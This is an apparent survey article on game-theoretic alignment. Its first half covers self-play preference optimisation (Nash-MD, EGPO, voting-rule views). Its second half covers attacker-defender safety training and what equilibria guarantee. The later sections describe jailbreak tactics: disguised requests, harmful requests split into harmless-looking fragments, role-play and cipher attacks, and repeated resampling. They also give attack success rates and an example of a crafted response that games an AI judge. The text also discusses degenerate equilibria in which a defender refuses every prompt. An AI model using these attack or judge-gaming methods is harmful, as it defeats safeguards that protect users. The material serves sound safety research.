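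Here η is the step size, and "∝" means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. SPO and SPPO, two 2024 methods whose names both stand for self-play preference optimisation, build on this idea. SPO samples several responses to a prompt, rewards each with its win rate against the others, and updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. SPPO fits log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) to η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) by regression.

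Both methods have the usual no-regret guarantee that if the average regret is at most ε, no response beats the average of all the policies seen in training with probability above 1/2 + ε. Reaching this point takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025).

The final policy can do much worse. In the three-response cycle, one exact update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium π\* to the current policy by

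log Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) − η · P(π\* ≻ π_t).

The second term is always η/2, because the equilibrium policy wins half the time against every response in the cycle. The first term is at least η/2, because the exponential function is convex and the current policy's average win rate against itself is one half. The divergence therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some responses do better than others against the current policy, so the policy spirals outward as in the game xy.

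Each new policy nevertheless beats the one before it. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), whose exact version uses the same update. A developer who tested each model only against its predecessor would see steady progress while the policy moved further from equilibrium.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, makes the final policy converge by pulling it towards a reference policy μ, usually the starting model. Each update has two steps:

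π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−ητ} · μ(y)^{ητ}
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t))

Each update moves the policy slightly towards the reference policy μ, then improves it against the resulting mixture. The target is the equilibrium of a game that penalizes each player by τ times its KL divergence from μ. This equilibrium is unique, and with a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence from it to the final policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. For τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The bound doesn't grow with the number of possible responses, and developers don't have to store old models.

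The penalty also changes which policy Nash-MD converges to. In the three-response cycle, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, it converges to a policy that produces responses 1, 2 and 3 about 24%, 48% and 28% of the time, and response 2 beats this policy 53% of the time.

EGPO converges faster by applying the extragradient method with the responses' win rates in place of gradients. The KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per update, where η is the step size and β is the penalty strength. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, with a weak enough penalty and a uniform reference policy, the final policy comes within ε of the original game's equilibrium.

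The proof, however, requires the step size η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, a thousand updates at the largest allowed step cut the bound on the divergence to less than a millionth of its initial value. With 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses, that step is so small that the guarantee has no practical use.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) shows that the final policy can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. It uses an *optimistic* version of the simple update, which is computed as if the latest change in win rates will continue. After an initial phase, the error shrinks exponentially, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The cycle meets this condition, but the condition fails if we add a fourth response that loses to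 the other three. Realistic language games are unlikely to meet it, because most strings of tokens are gibberish.

### Tables of probabilities and networks

Most of these proofs treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. An update can then change one probability and affect the others only through rescaling. But in a neural network, every weight affects many responses to many prompts.

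| Method | What converges | To which equilibrium | Policies the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | The average of all versions | The original game's | Tables |
| Nash-MD | The final policy | The penalised game's | Tables |
| Optimistic update | The final policy | The original game's, if one uses every response | Tables |
| EGPO | The final policy | The penalised game's, or nearly the original's if the penalty is weak | Tables |
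| Proximal self-play, the basis of Nash Prox | The final policy | The penalised game's | Networks that meet strong conditions |

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient training on a policy's parameters. The objective is not convex in these parameters, so global convergence isn't guaranteed without further assumptions. The paper's main assumption is that the gradient is small only where the policy is nearly unexploitable, apart from an error that depends on how well the network can approximate the right policy. This rules out poor policies at which training might otherwise stall. The assumption holds for tabular policies and some well-behaved parameterised ones, but the paper doesn't show that it holds for large language models.

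Even with this assumption, their proof for plain self-play works only if the penalty for drifting from the reference is strong enough. To remove that restriction, they add a second penalty for drifting from a recent version of the policy. They solve this easier game approximately, replace the recent version with the result, and repeat. The final policy then converges however weak the reference penalty is. In the general case with many prompts, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million for an error of 0.01 if the constants are 1. Their practical method, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the network's weights instead of the repeated games, and the theorem doesn't cover this change.

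*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses assume the preferences that determine the payoffs are fixed and known, whereas a developer has to learn them from comparisons during training. A policy that rarely writes a good response collects few comparisons about it, so in related methods based on a single score, the data needed can grow exponentially as the drift penalty weakens. The paper's method counters this by deliberately exploring.

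### Results with language models

The oldest scores are now mainly of historical interest. Munos and colleagues originally tested Nash-MD on summarising online posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF baseline and 59.2% against plain self-play. A model trained only to beat the fixed starting model did so 94% of the time but lost to the RLHF baseline 85% of the time, so a high win rate against one weak opponent was a poor guide to results against others. Munos and colleagues did not present these results as proof that their method was better, because Nash-MD and the RLHF baseline learned from different models of human preference.

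In 2024, Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of DNO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, here GPT-4o. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the game. In each round, the model learned from pairs drawn from its own responses and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also rated the responses and judged the final test. Removing GPT-4o's example responses, removing data from earlier rounds, or training only on pairs in which GPT-4o's response won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. With open models as raters instead of GPT-4o, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%, so the gains did not depend entirely on using the same model as rater and judge. Tsai and colleagues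 say the theoretical guarantees don't apply to the practical method, which filters pairs by rating and keeps a single model at the end.

More recent methods show smaller differences. Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for ten passes through the data. They treated another model of the same size as the true source of preferences, both in training and in the final comparison of the two best versions from each method.

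| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | – |
| Nash-MD, Zhou and colleagues' implementation | 73% | 44–47% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation, another game-based method | 70–72% | 47–49% |
| Nash-MD, standard library implementation | 55% | 26% |

The two implementations of Nash-MD differ by 18 points against the starting model, far more than EGPO's lead over the better one. Small choices in how a tabular update is turned into gradient steps can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm. EGPO requires sampling evenly from all meaningful responses. Zhou and colleagues could only approximate this by making the model's sampling more random.

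Zhou and colleagues also see non-transitive preferences in these results, because magnetic preference optimisation had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD head to head. Both methods beat the starting model, so the preferences don't form a cycle. A ranking could still reproduce which model wins each pairing, though Bradley–Terry scores could not match the exact win rates.

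Tiapkin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a larger, separate model as the judge. Nash Prox beat Online IPO, a form of plain self-play, in 56.3% of comparisons and Online DPO in 53.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO, which they estimated would take about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration. Online DPO is not designed to find an equilibrium and diverged in a small synthetic game, but with language models it beat Online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons. Winning such comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a method is close to equilibrium, because the opponents are a few finished models rather than a policy trained to find the winner's weaknesses.

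### The equilibrium as a voting rule

If responses are candidates and raters are voters, the equilibrium policy is a *maximal lottery*, which picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. Researchers also call it the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that RLHF without a drift penalty corresponds instead to the Borda count, a voting rule that picks the candidate with the best average win rate.

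Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, work out when the lottery is needed. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If there are no exact ties, the game has a pure equilibrium if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, and in the only equilibrium both players always give that response. A score can represent all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. A Condorcet winner can exist even when no such score does, because three of the responses it beats can form a cycle among themselves.

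RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner even without a cycle. In an example from the same paper, two raters rank the responses 1, 2, 3 and three raters rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But RLHF picks response 1, which has a higher average win rate (70% compared with 60%) because every rater prefers it to response 2. This isn't obviously the wrong choice, since two raters rank response 3 last and nobody ranks response 1 last.

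Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. The proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, with some responses more likely to rank highly but none overwhelmingly so. In this model, the preferences of an unlimited population of raters would fit a Bradley–Terry score exactly. The cycles arise because a few raters rank very many responses, so the theorem mostly concerns small panels and not how often whole populations have cyclic preferences.

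When there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts probability only on responses in the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. This property is called Smith consistency. In the three-response cycle, the Smith set contains all three responses. Larger Smith sets can contain responses that have zero probability at equilibrium.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study which other payoffs keep these properties. Suppose the payoff is Ψ(P), where P is the preference probability. The game always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t under one half and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above it. The game can therefore select the right winner even if the preference model gets the size of every majority wrong. If Ψ is continuous at one half,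 Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), which means that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the payoff's difference from Ψ(1/2). Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice don't guarantee this symmetry.

The properties allow many different mixtures. In the three-response cycle, using log-odds as the payoff changes the equilibrium from (33%, 50%, 17%) to about (32%, 53%, 15%). Counting only which response wins each majority gives each response one third. All three payoffs are Smith consistent, so the exact probabilities depend partly on the designer's choice of payoff.

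The mixture also doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium policy writes that response every time. Under *preference matching*, a policy would instead write the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no practical payoff achieves this in general, meaning that none makes every possible set of target probabilities the game's only equilibrium. They assume that the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, that a response always gets the same payoff against itself, and that neither rule depends on the number of responses. A payoff that depends on the number of responses can achieve preference matching, but for a language model that number is enormous and usually unknown.

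Gölz and colleagues judge the voting rules by how well they serve people on average. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and chooses between two responses with probabilities given by that person's own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

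Suppose two people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, while three people get 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B. The average utility is 0.70 for A and only 0.36 for B. If β is 5, the three people choose B only 62% of the time because their preference is weak, and A wins about 62% of all comparisons. If β is 50, they choose B 99% of the time, and B wins about 60% of all comparisons. Inconsistent answers therefore carry information about how strongly people feel, and that information disappears as people answer more consistently.

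For large β, NLHF's distortion is about β/2. At β = 5, the equilibrium policy could therefore achieve as little as about 40% of the best possible average utility. No method can guarantee more if each person makes a single comparison. RLHF's distortion is at least about β without a limit on drift from the reference model. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in β or be unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare. Even then, NLHF keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the limit.

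Other researchers have turned the game into a Stackelberg game. Tiapkin and colleagues mention this as a way to break the symmetry between the players. If the follower sees only the leader's policy, the order of play doesn't change the game's value, by the minimax theorem. If the follower sees the leader's actual response, randomizing no longer helps the leader. In the three-response cycle, the leader then does best by always choosing response 2, which loses to the best reply only 60% of the time. The follower instead learns to turn a given draft into a response that people prefer.

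### Preferred, but not necessarily safe or true

The payoff depends only on which answer raters prefer, not on whether it is true or safe. If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to every alternative, that answer is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always gives it. The opponent only writes a competing answer, so it can't point out the error, as a debate opponent could try to do. Similarly, the policy refuses a dangerous request only if raters prefer refusals. Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO's responses to harmful requests explained the harm and suggested a safe alternative, but their preference data included comparisons about safety.

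The equilibrium also reflects the raters' errors, and Tiapkin and colleagues list the reinforcement of annotators' biases among the risks of their method. If the preference model is never wrong by more than δ on any pair of responses, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game has a true exploitability of at most δ. But this bound requires accuracy on every pair, including pairs with strange responses that no rater has seen. If the model wrongly ranks one string of gibberish above everything else, the equilibrium policy produces that string every time, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Pessimistic reward models address the same problem by lowering scores that the data don't support.

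AI judges have such weaknesses. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "model" that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-play against such a judge would reward the policy for finding that response.

Small errors in the preference model affect which responses the policy writes more than they affect its exploitability. Suppose P(1 ≻ 2) in the three-response cycle is really 0.501, but the preference model estimates 0.499. The true equilibrium policy writes response 1 about 40% of the time, while the policy computed from the estimate always writes response 2. The second policy's exploitability is only 0.001, but people who prefer response 1 never see it. A drift penalty makes such jumps smaller. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium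 Learning*, use the same kind of game to rank AI systems, and show that with a suitable penalty the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to the error in the payoffs, and less when the penalty is stronger. Errors in the estimated preferences still directly affect the equilibrium, so they correct the estimates for bias before solving the game.

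## What an equilibrium between attacker and defender guarantees

Unlike self-play on preferences, attacker-defender training uses safety as the payoff. Its proponents argue that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. Jaques's talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025) presents this as a step towards "a provably safe model". The proof is short and relies mostly on the assumption that the players have reached an equilibrium.

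### The theorem and its proof

The result comes from Liu and colleagues, who call their method Self-RedTeam. In the idealised game, the attacker writes a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model scores the pair. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe response scores between 0 and 1 depending on its quality, and a refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt.

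The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt:

1. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's score to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker can't improve on its current strategy, so the defender's current score must already be −1.
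3. A defender that refused everything would score 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so the pair is not at equilibrium after all.

At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching to refusal, so its average score is at least 0. The attacker also can't gain by switching prompts, so no prompt would push the defender below that average. This second fact is already very close to the theorem's conclusion, because it means that no attacker could do better than the trained one. To verify it directly, a developer would have to search every possible prompt for a successful attack, which would make the theorem unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

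The theorem also assumes that each player can change while the other stays the same. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights, so updating the defender also changes the attacker. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a small step for the defender changes the attacker's payoff in proportion to the inner product of the two roles' gradients. Training on both objectives at once can stop where these gradients cancel, even if an attacker with its own weights could still improve.

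### Safe on average

Language models sample their responses, and when the defender randomises, the proof limits only its *average* score on each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts. On the first, a refusal scores 0 and no response scores higher. On the second, a refusal scores 0, a helpful and safe response scores 1, and an unsafe response scores −1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent the second prompt, the defender would give the helpful response with probability 1/2 and the unsafe one otherwise.

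These strategies form a Nash equilibrium with a value of 0. The defender can't score higher on the first prompt, and its plan for the second doesn't affect its score because the attacker never sends that prompt. The attacker gains nothing by switching, since the second prompt also gives an average of 0. But a user who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe response half the time.

The example works because helpful responses can offset harmful ones in the average score. If every safe response scored 0, an average of 0 would rule out unsafe responses. With safe responses worth up to 1, the failure rate on a single prompt can reach at most one half.

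In games like this, equilibrium attackers avoid exactly the prompts where the problem arises. La Malfa and colleagues call a prompt malicious if no safe response to it scores above 0. If any such prompts exist, an equilibrium attacker sends only those, because any other prompt would let a good defender earn a positive score. The defender's responses to all other prompts then don't affect its payoff.

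Wen and colleagues close this gap with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to play a best response to each prompt separately. The defender can then give only the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, since moving probability from a worse response to a better one would raise its average score. A safe fallback such as a refusal scores at least 0, so the highest-scoring responses do too, and every response the defender might give is therefore safe. In the two-prompt example, the defender must always give the helpful response to the second prompt.

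The proof doesn't use the attacker's strategy, so a defender that responds optimally to every possible prompt is safe regardless of which attacker it trained against. The attacker only supplies training prompts. In practice, a defender gets direct feedback only on the prompts the attacker sends. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they use alternating training to approximate one. A model that samples from its full distribution can't reach an exact equilibrium because it gives every unsafe response some probability.

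### Close to equilibrium

The approximate version of the theorem is simplest when every safe response scores 0 and every unsafe one scores −1. The defender's average loss is then its failure rate. In an ε-equilibrium, the defender could gain at most ε by refusing everything, which would never fail, so its current failure rate is at most ε. The attacker could gain at most ε by switching to its best prompt, so the failure rate on any prompt is at most 2ε.

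A defender can reach this limit. If it fails with probability ε on the prompt the attacker sends and 2ε on another prompt, each player could gain exactly ε by changing strategy.

If ε is 0.01, the limit is 2%. At that rate, an attacker who can resend the same prompt and get a fresh random response each time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an ε of about 0.0001.

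The table shows the highest failure rate that each condition allows on a single prompt.

| Condition | Every safe response scores 0 | Safe responses score up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 50% |
| ε-equilibrium | 2ε | 50% + ε |
| Best response to every prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Within ε of a best response on every prompt | ε | ε |

The same arithmetic can rule out an equilibrium. If a known prompt gets an unsafe response 80% of the time, the pair can't be an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.4, even if the training curves look stable. A defender that always gives the same response to a prompt has a failure rate of either 0 or 1 on each prompt, so it can be in an ε-equilibrium with ε below 0.5 only if it is safe on every prompt. A single jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, rules out such an equilibrium.

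*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) studies defenders that decide at each turn whether it is safe to answer. If the defender misses a danger with probability at most δ per turn, its failure probability over N turns can be as high as Nδ. The share of helpfulness lost to false alarms doesn't grow with the length of the conversation, provided helpfulness adds up turn by turn. A defender built for long conversations may therefore have to accept more unnecessary refusals.

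### Refusing everything

The proof of the theorem compares the defender with one that refuses every prompt, which is itself a solution to the game. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa et al.) proves this for conversations of any fixed length in which the defender scores −1 if the attacker obtains something harmful and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that a conversation consisting only of refusals is never harmful. Refusing everything then always scores 0, which is the maximum. The attacker can't change that score, so this defender forms an equilibrium with any attacker.

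Rewarding helpful responses doesn't remove this equilibrium if the attacker can choose its prompts freely. *The Attacker in the Mirror* describes two extremes, a defender that refuses everything and an oracle that refuses only when it has to and otherwise gives the most helpful safe response. Against an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, both score 0 and are at equilibrium, so the equilibrium payoff is the same for a useless defender as for the oracle.

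### Making refusal costly

The game can include benign requests, which the defender should answer. Liu and colleagues give the attacker harmful and benign requests to rewrite. The attacker tries to disguise the harmful ones and make the benign ones look suspicious. The defender earns one reward for avoiding harmful responses and another for refusing only harmful prompts. If each reward has a weight of 1, the defender's scores are as follows.

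| Prompt | Response | Harm reward | Refusal reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium strategy, because the attacker would respond by sending only benign prompts, and the defender would then do better by answering them. If the defender can always tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can score the maximum of 2 every time, so an equilibrium defender has to score 2 on every prompt. This also excludes the coin-tossing defender. But the theorem's assumptions don't quite match this payoff, because with these weights a harmful response to a benign prompt scores as much as a refusal.

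Other methods use the same idea. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes benign requests from a separate dataset into the defender's training, and *GPT-Red* (2026) rewards defenders for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack.

Including benign requests in the game helps less when a prompt doesn't reveal its sender's purpose. Suppose the defender scores −1 for answering a sender who means harm, 1 for answering any other sender, and 0 for refusing. It then does best by answering whenever fewer than half of the senders mean harm, even if it knows that this will help some attackers.

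*Reflections and Fragments* shows that the conflict between helping users and stopping attackers can be unavoidable. An attacker can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, so that only the last answer completes the harm. If the defender sees only the current prompt, it has to treat the last part the same way whether it comes from an attacker or an ordinary user, so it is as likely to help one as the other. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve this in general, because the part that reveals the attack may have come earlier.

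La Malfa and colleagues' solution is a *watchman*, a running record of whatever earlier information affects whether the next answer is safe. Under their assumptions, a defender with an exact watchman never fails and still helps ordinary users. One assumption is that every answer these users need is safe to give. The record may need 2ᵐ different states to track m parts of a harmful request, but m bits are enough to store it.

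### Constraints and penalties

Liu and colleagues also propose treating usefulness as a constraint. The defender may use only policies that don't refuse benign requests, and the attacker must remain able to write benign prompts. The payoff stays zero-sum, and they argue that the theorem applies unchanged against every permitted attacker.

But the original proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt, and these constraints may forbid those strategies. A repaired proof would have to assume that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt without refusing benign ones. It would also need to allow attackers to use any rewrite of a harmful request that the guarantee is supposed to cover.

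*Reflections and Fragments* treats safety as a constraint and helpfulness as the objective. La Malfa and colleagues look for the defender with the highest worst-case helpfulness among those that never fail. Refusing everything satisfies the constraint but gets the lowest possible helpfulness score. The watchman defender is optimal under two further assumptions. Helpfulness must add up turn by turn, and whenever the watchman blocks an ordinary user, some attacker must be able to reach the same situation and cause harm if the defender answers.

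Developers can't enforce exact constraints on a neural network, so Liu and colleagues replace them with penalties for breaking the rules. The payoffs then no longer sum to zero. But if each penalty depends only on the player's own policy, adding each player's penalty to the other's payoff makes the game zero-sum again without changing either player's best response.

Liu and colleagues argue that the error from using the penalised game in place of the constrained one vanishes as the penalties grow without limit, and stays bounded if they are large enough. They take the defender's success rate of nearly 100% in training as a sign that their penalties are large enough. But that rate measures performance against the trained attacker, which may have missed prompts where the defender fails.

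Bonuses for good intermediate steps can change the equilibrium too. In a one-turn game where the defender scores 0 whatever it does, a small bonus for answering makes answering every time its only optimal strategy. La Malfa and colleagues prove that step-by-step rewards of a particular form, which add up to the same constant over every conversation, leave all equilibria unchanged.

### Payoffs that don't sum to zero

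In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that the attacker and defender shouldn't have exactly opposite goals. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They consider this too easy for the attacker and expect the resulting defender not to be robust.

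In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, the attacker rewrites requests to make the defender mistake harmful ones for benign ones, or the reverse. When the original request is harmful, the attacker earns reward if the defender complies, and the defender earns reward for *deflecting*, which means offering safe information on a related subject. When the request is benign, the defender earns reward for complying, and the attacker earns it if the defender deflects. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request always ranks below one that preserves it. The players are separate models, partly because Paulus and colleagues consider any model that can write harmful attacks unsafe as a defender.

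Each player's objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Paulus and colleagues argue that this gives the game a unique equilibrium if policies are tables of probabilities. For each prompt, the defender has a single best distribution over responses, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has a single best reply to that defender. The claim about the defender requires each prompt to reveal which request it came from. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a benign request, the defender's best distribution depends on how often the attacker uses the prompt for each, and the argument for uniqueness no longer holds.

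Liu and colleagues' proof does not apply without a zero-sum payoff, because an attacker with its own goals may have no reason to use the prompt that is worst for the defender. Any safety guarantee then has to come from the defender's best response to each prompt, as it does for Wen and colleagues. The drift penalty weakens that guarantee because, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy only reweights the reference model's responses by exp(reward/β), so every response the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability.

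Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful prompt 99% of the time, and every safe response earns a reward 1 higher than every unsafe one. If β is 0.1, the defender still complies about 0.45% of the time at the exact equilibrium, so an attacker who tries the prompt fifty times has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When the attacker moves last

Outside training, the defender commits first, since a company releases a model and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. The objective in Liu and colleagues' theorem has the opposite order. It is a minimum over attackers of the maximum over defenders, so the defender responds to an attacker that has already committed. The order makes no difference at an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but it can matter a great deal for networks that can't represent the equilibrium.

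Suppose a small defender can learn to resist either role-play attacks or attacks in cipher, but not both. If the attacker commits first to one kind, the defender learns to resist it and never fails. If the defender commits first, the attacker uses the other kind and always succeeds. Choosing one of two such defenders at random for each prompt would halve the attacker's success rate, but an attacker who tries five times would still succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

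The order of moves within a conversation also matters. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats each of the defender's responses as a commitment that the attacker sees before writing the next prompt. A response that redirects the user to a safer subject may be harmless by itself but give the attacker a better next move, so the defender has to plan several turns ahead.

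Developers can keep repairing a released model, but attackers can strike between repairs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses repeated testing and repair, assuming that each remaining attack has at least a probability q of being discovered per round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If there are N possible attacks, testing and repair remove all of them within about ln(N/δ)/q rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million possible attacks and q and δ both 1%, that is about 1,840 rounds.

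The assumption about q is demanding because it requires testers to find, on average, 1% of all remaining attacks in each round, or 10,000 when a million remain. Testers who find attacks one at a time could reach that rate only if each repair also blocked many related attacks.

If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the model accepts longer conversations, the defender may never be completely safe. Suppose there is an endless list of attacks and the defender blocks one per round, in order. Every attack eventually stops working, but after any number of rounds some attacks still work, and an attacker needs only one.

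Majumdar and Chavan also describe the more modest goal of making attacks unprofitable. In their Stackelberg game, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on fast repairs, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If the defender spends enough, the attacker's best choice is not to search. The model may still have weaknesses at this equilibrium, so an attacker with more to gain may find it worthwhile to search.

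Good average performance does not guarantee safety against an attacker who moves last. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues construct a safety monitor that is wrong on an arbitrarily small share of test conversations but fails every time against an attacker who uses one of them. In a game where safe responses score 0 and unsafe ones score −1, the defender's exploitability is its failure rate on the worst possible prompt. A developer who releases only the defender needs this rate to be small, whether or not the two trained players are at equilibrium. The failure rate on the worst prompt found by the training attacker is only a lower bound on it.

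## What attacker-defender training has achieved

Attacker-defender training has made language models much harder to attack. At equilibrium, the safety theorem would require the defender to be safe on every prompt, but none of the defenders in the experiments below is. In some of the experiments, the attacker stopped improving while the defender still had weaknesses.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

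A round of Self-RedTeam, the shared-model method of Liu and colleagues, has five steps:

1. The model receives a seed request from a set of 26,000. Half are harmful, and half are harmless requests worded like harmful ones.
2. As the attacker, the model reasons in private and rewrites the seed to mislead the defender.
3. As the defender, it sees only the rewritten prompt. It reasons in private again, then answers or refuses.
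4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. These labels determine the harm and refusal rewards. The attacker also earns a bonus if a harmful seed stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless, and both roles earn one for keeping to the required format.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared weights to favour outputs that scored well in either role. The algorithm compares each reward only with others earned in the same role, which Liu and colleagues found critical when one model learns from two opposed rewards.

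The full method also trains the model on 30,000 ordinary responses written by its original version. Training the largest model on the game alone cut its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 37% to 21%. Adding the ordinary responses restored the win rate to 38% but raised the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 27% to 37%.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained four models that already had standard safety training and one that had lost it. They tested the models on 11 fixed benchmarks and against three automated attack methods. The table shows results before and after training. The multi-turn attacks follow a plan across several messages. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

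| Model | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 87% → 54% | 88% → 62% | 87% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% → 49% | 88% → 80% | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% → 37% | 76% → 66% | 96% → 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 21% | – | 92% → 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B without safety training | 99% → 24% | – | 99% → 92% |

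Liu and colleagues report reductions of up to 95% in attack success, but such a large reduction can start from a low rate. Llama's failure rate on undisguised harmful requests, for example, fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The trained models still failed on 21–54% of disguised requests. These requests are single messages, like the attacks in the training game, so a defender at equilibrium would have to handle them safely. The trained models were therefore far from equilibrium. The multi-turn attacks lie outside the game, because the training attacker could send only one message.

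Training against a live attacker still worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions of Qwen2.5 14B also trained on the ordinary responses. The defender-only version soon handled its training attacks almost perfectly, but disguised requests from the benchmark succeeded against it 51% of the time, compared with 37% for the self-play version. Well-known jailbreak templates succeeded at almost the same rate against both (10.4% and 10.6%).

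Training only the attacker, against a frozen defender, produced repetitive attacks. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86% of them, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Only about 60% of the attacker-only rewrites kept the harmful or harmless character of the seed. However, self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

### How later methods compare

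Later methods that train the attacker and defender as separate models include Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame, Wen and colleagues' MAGIC, and AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of old attacks and rewards for varied ones.

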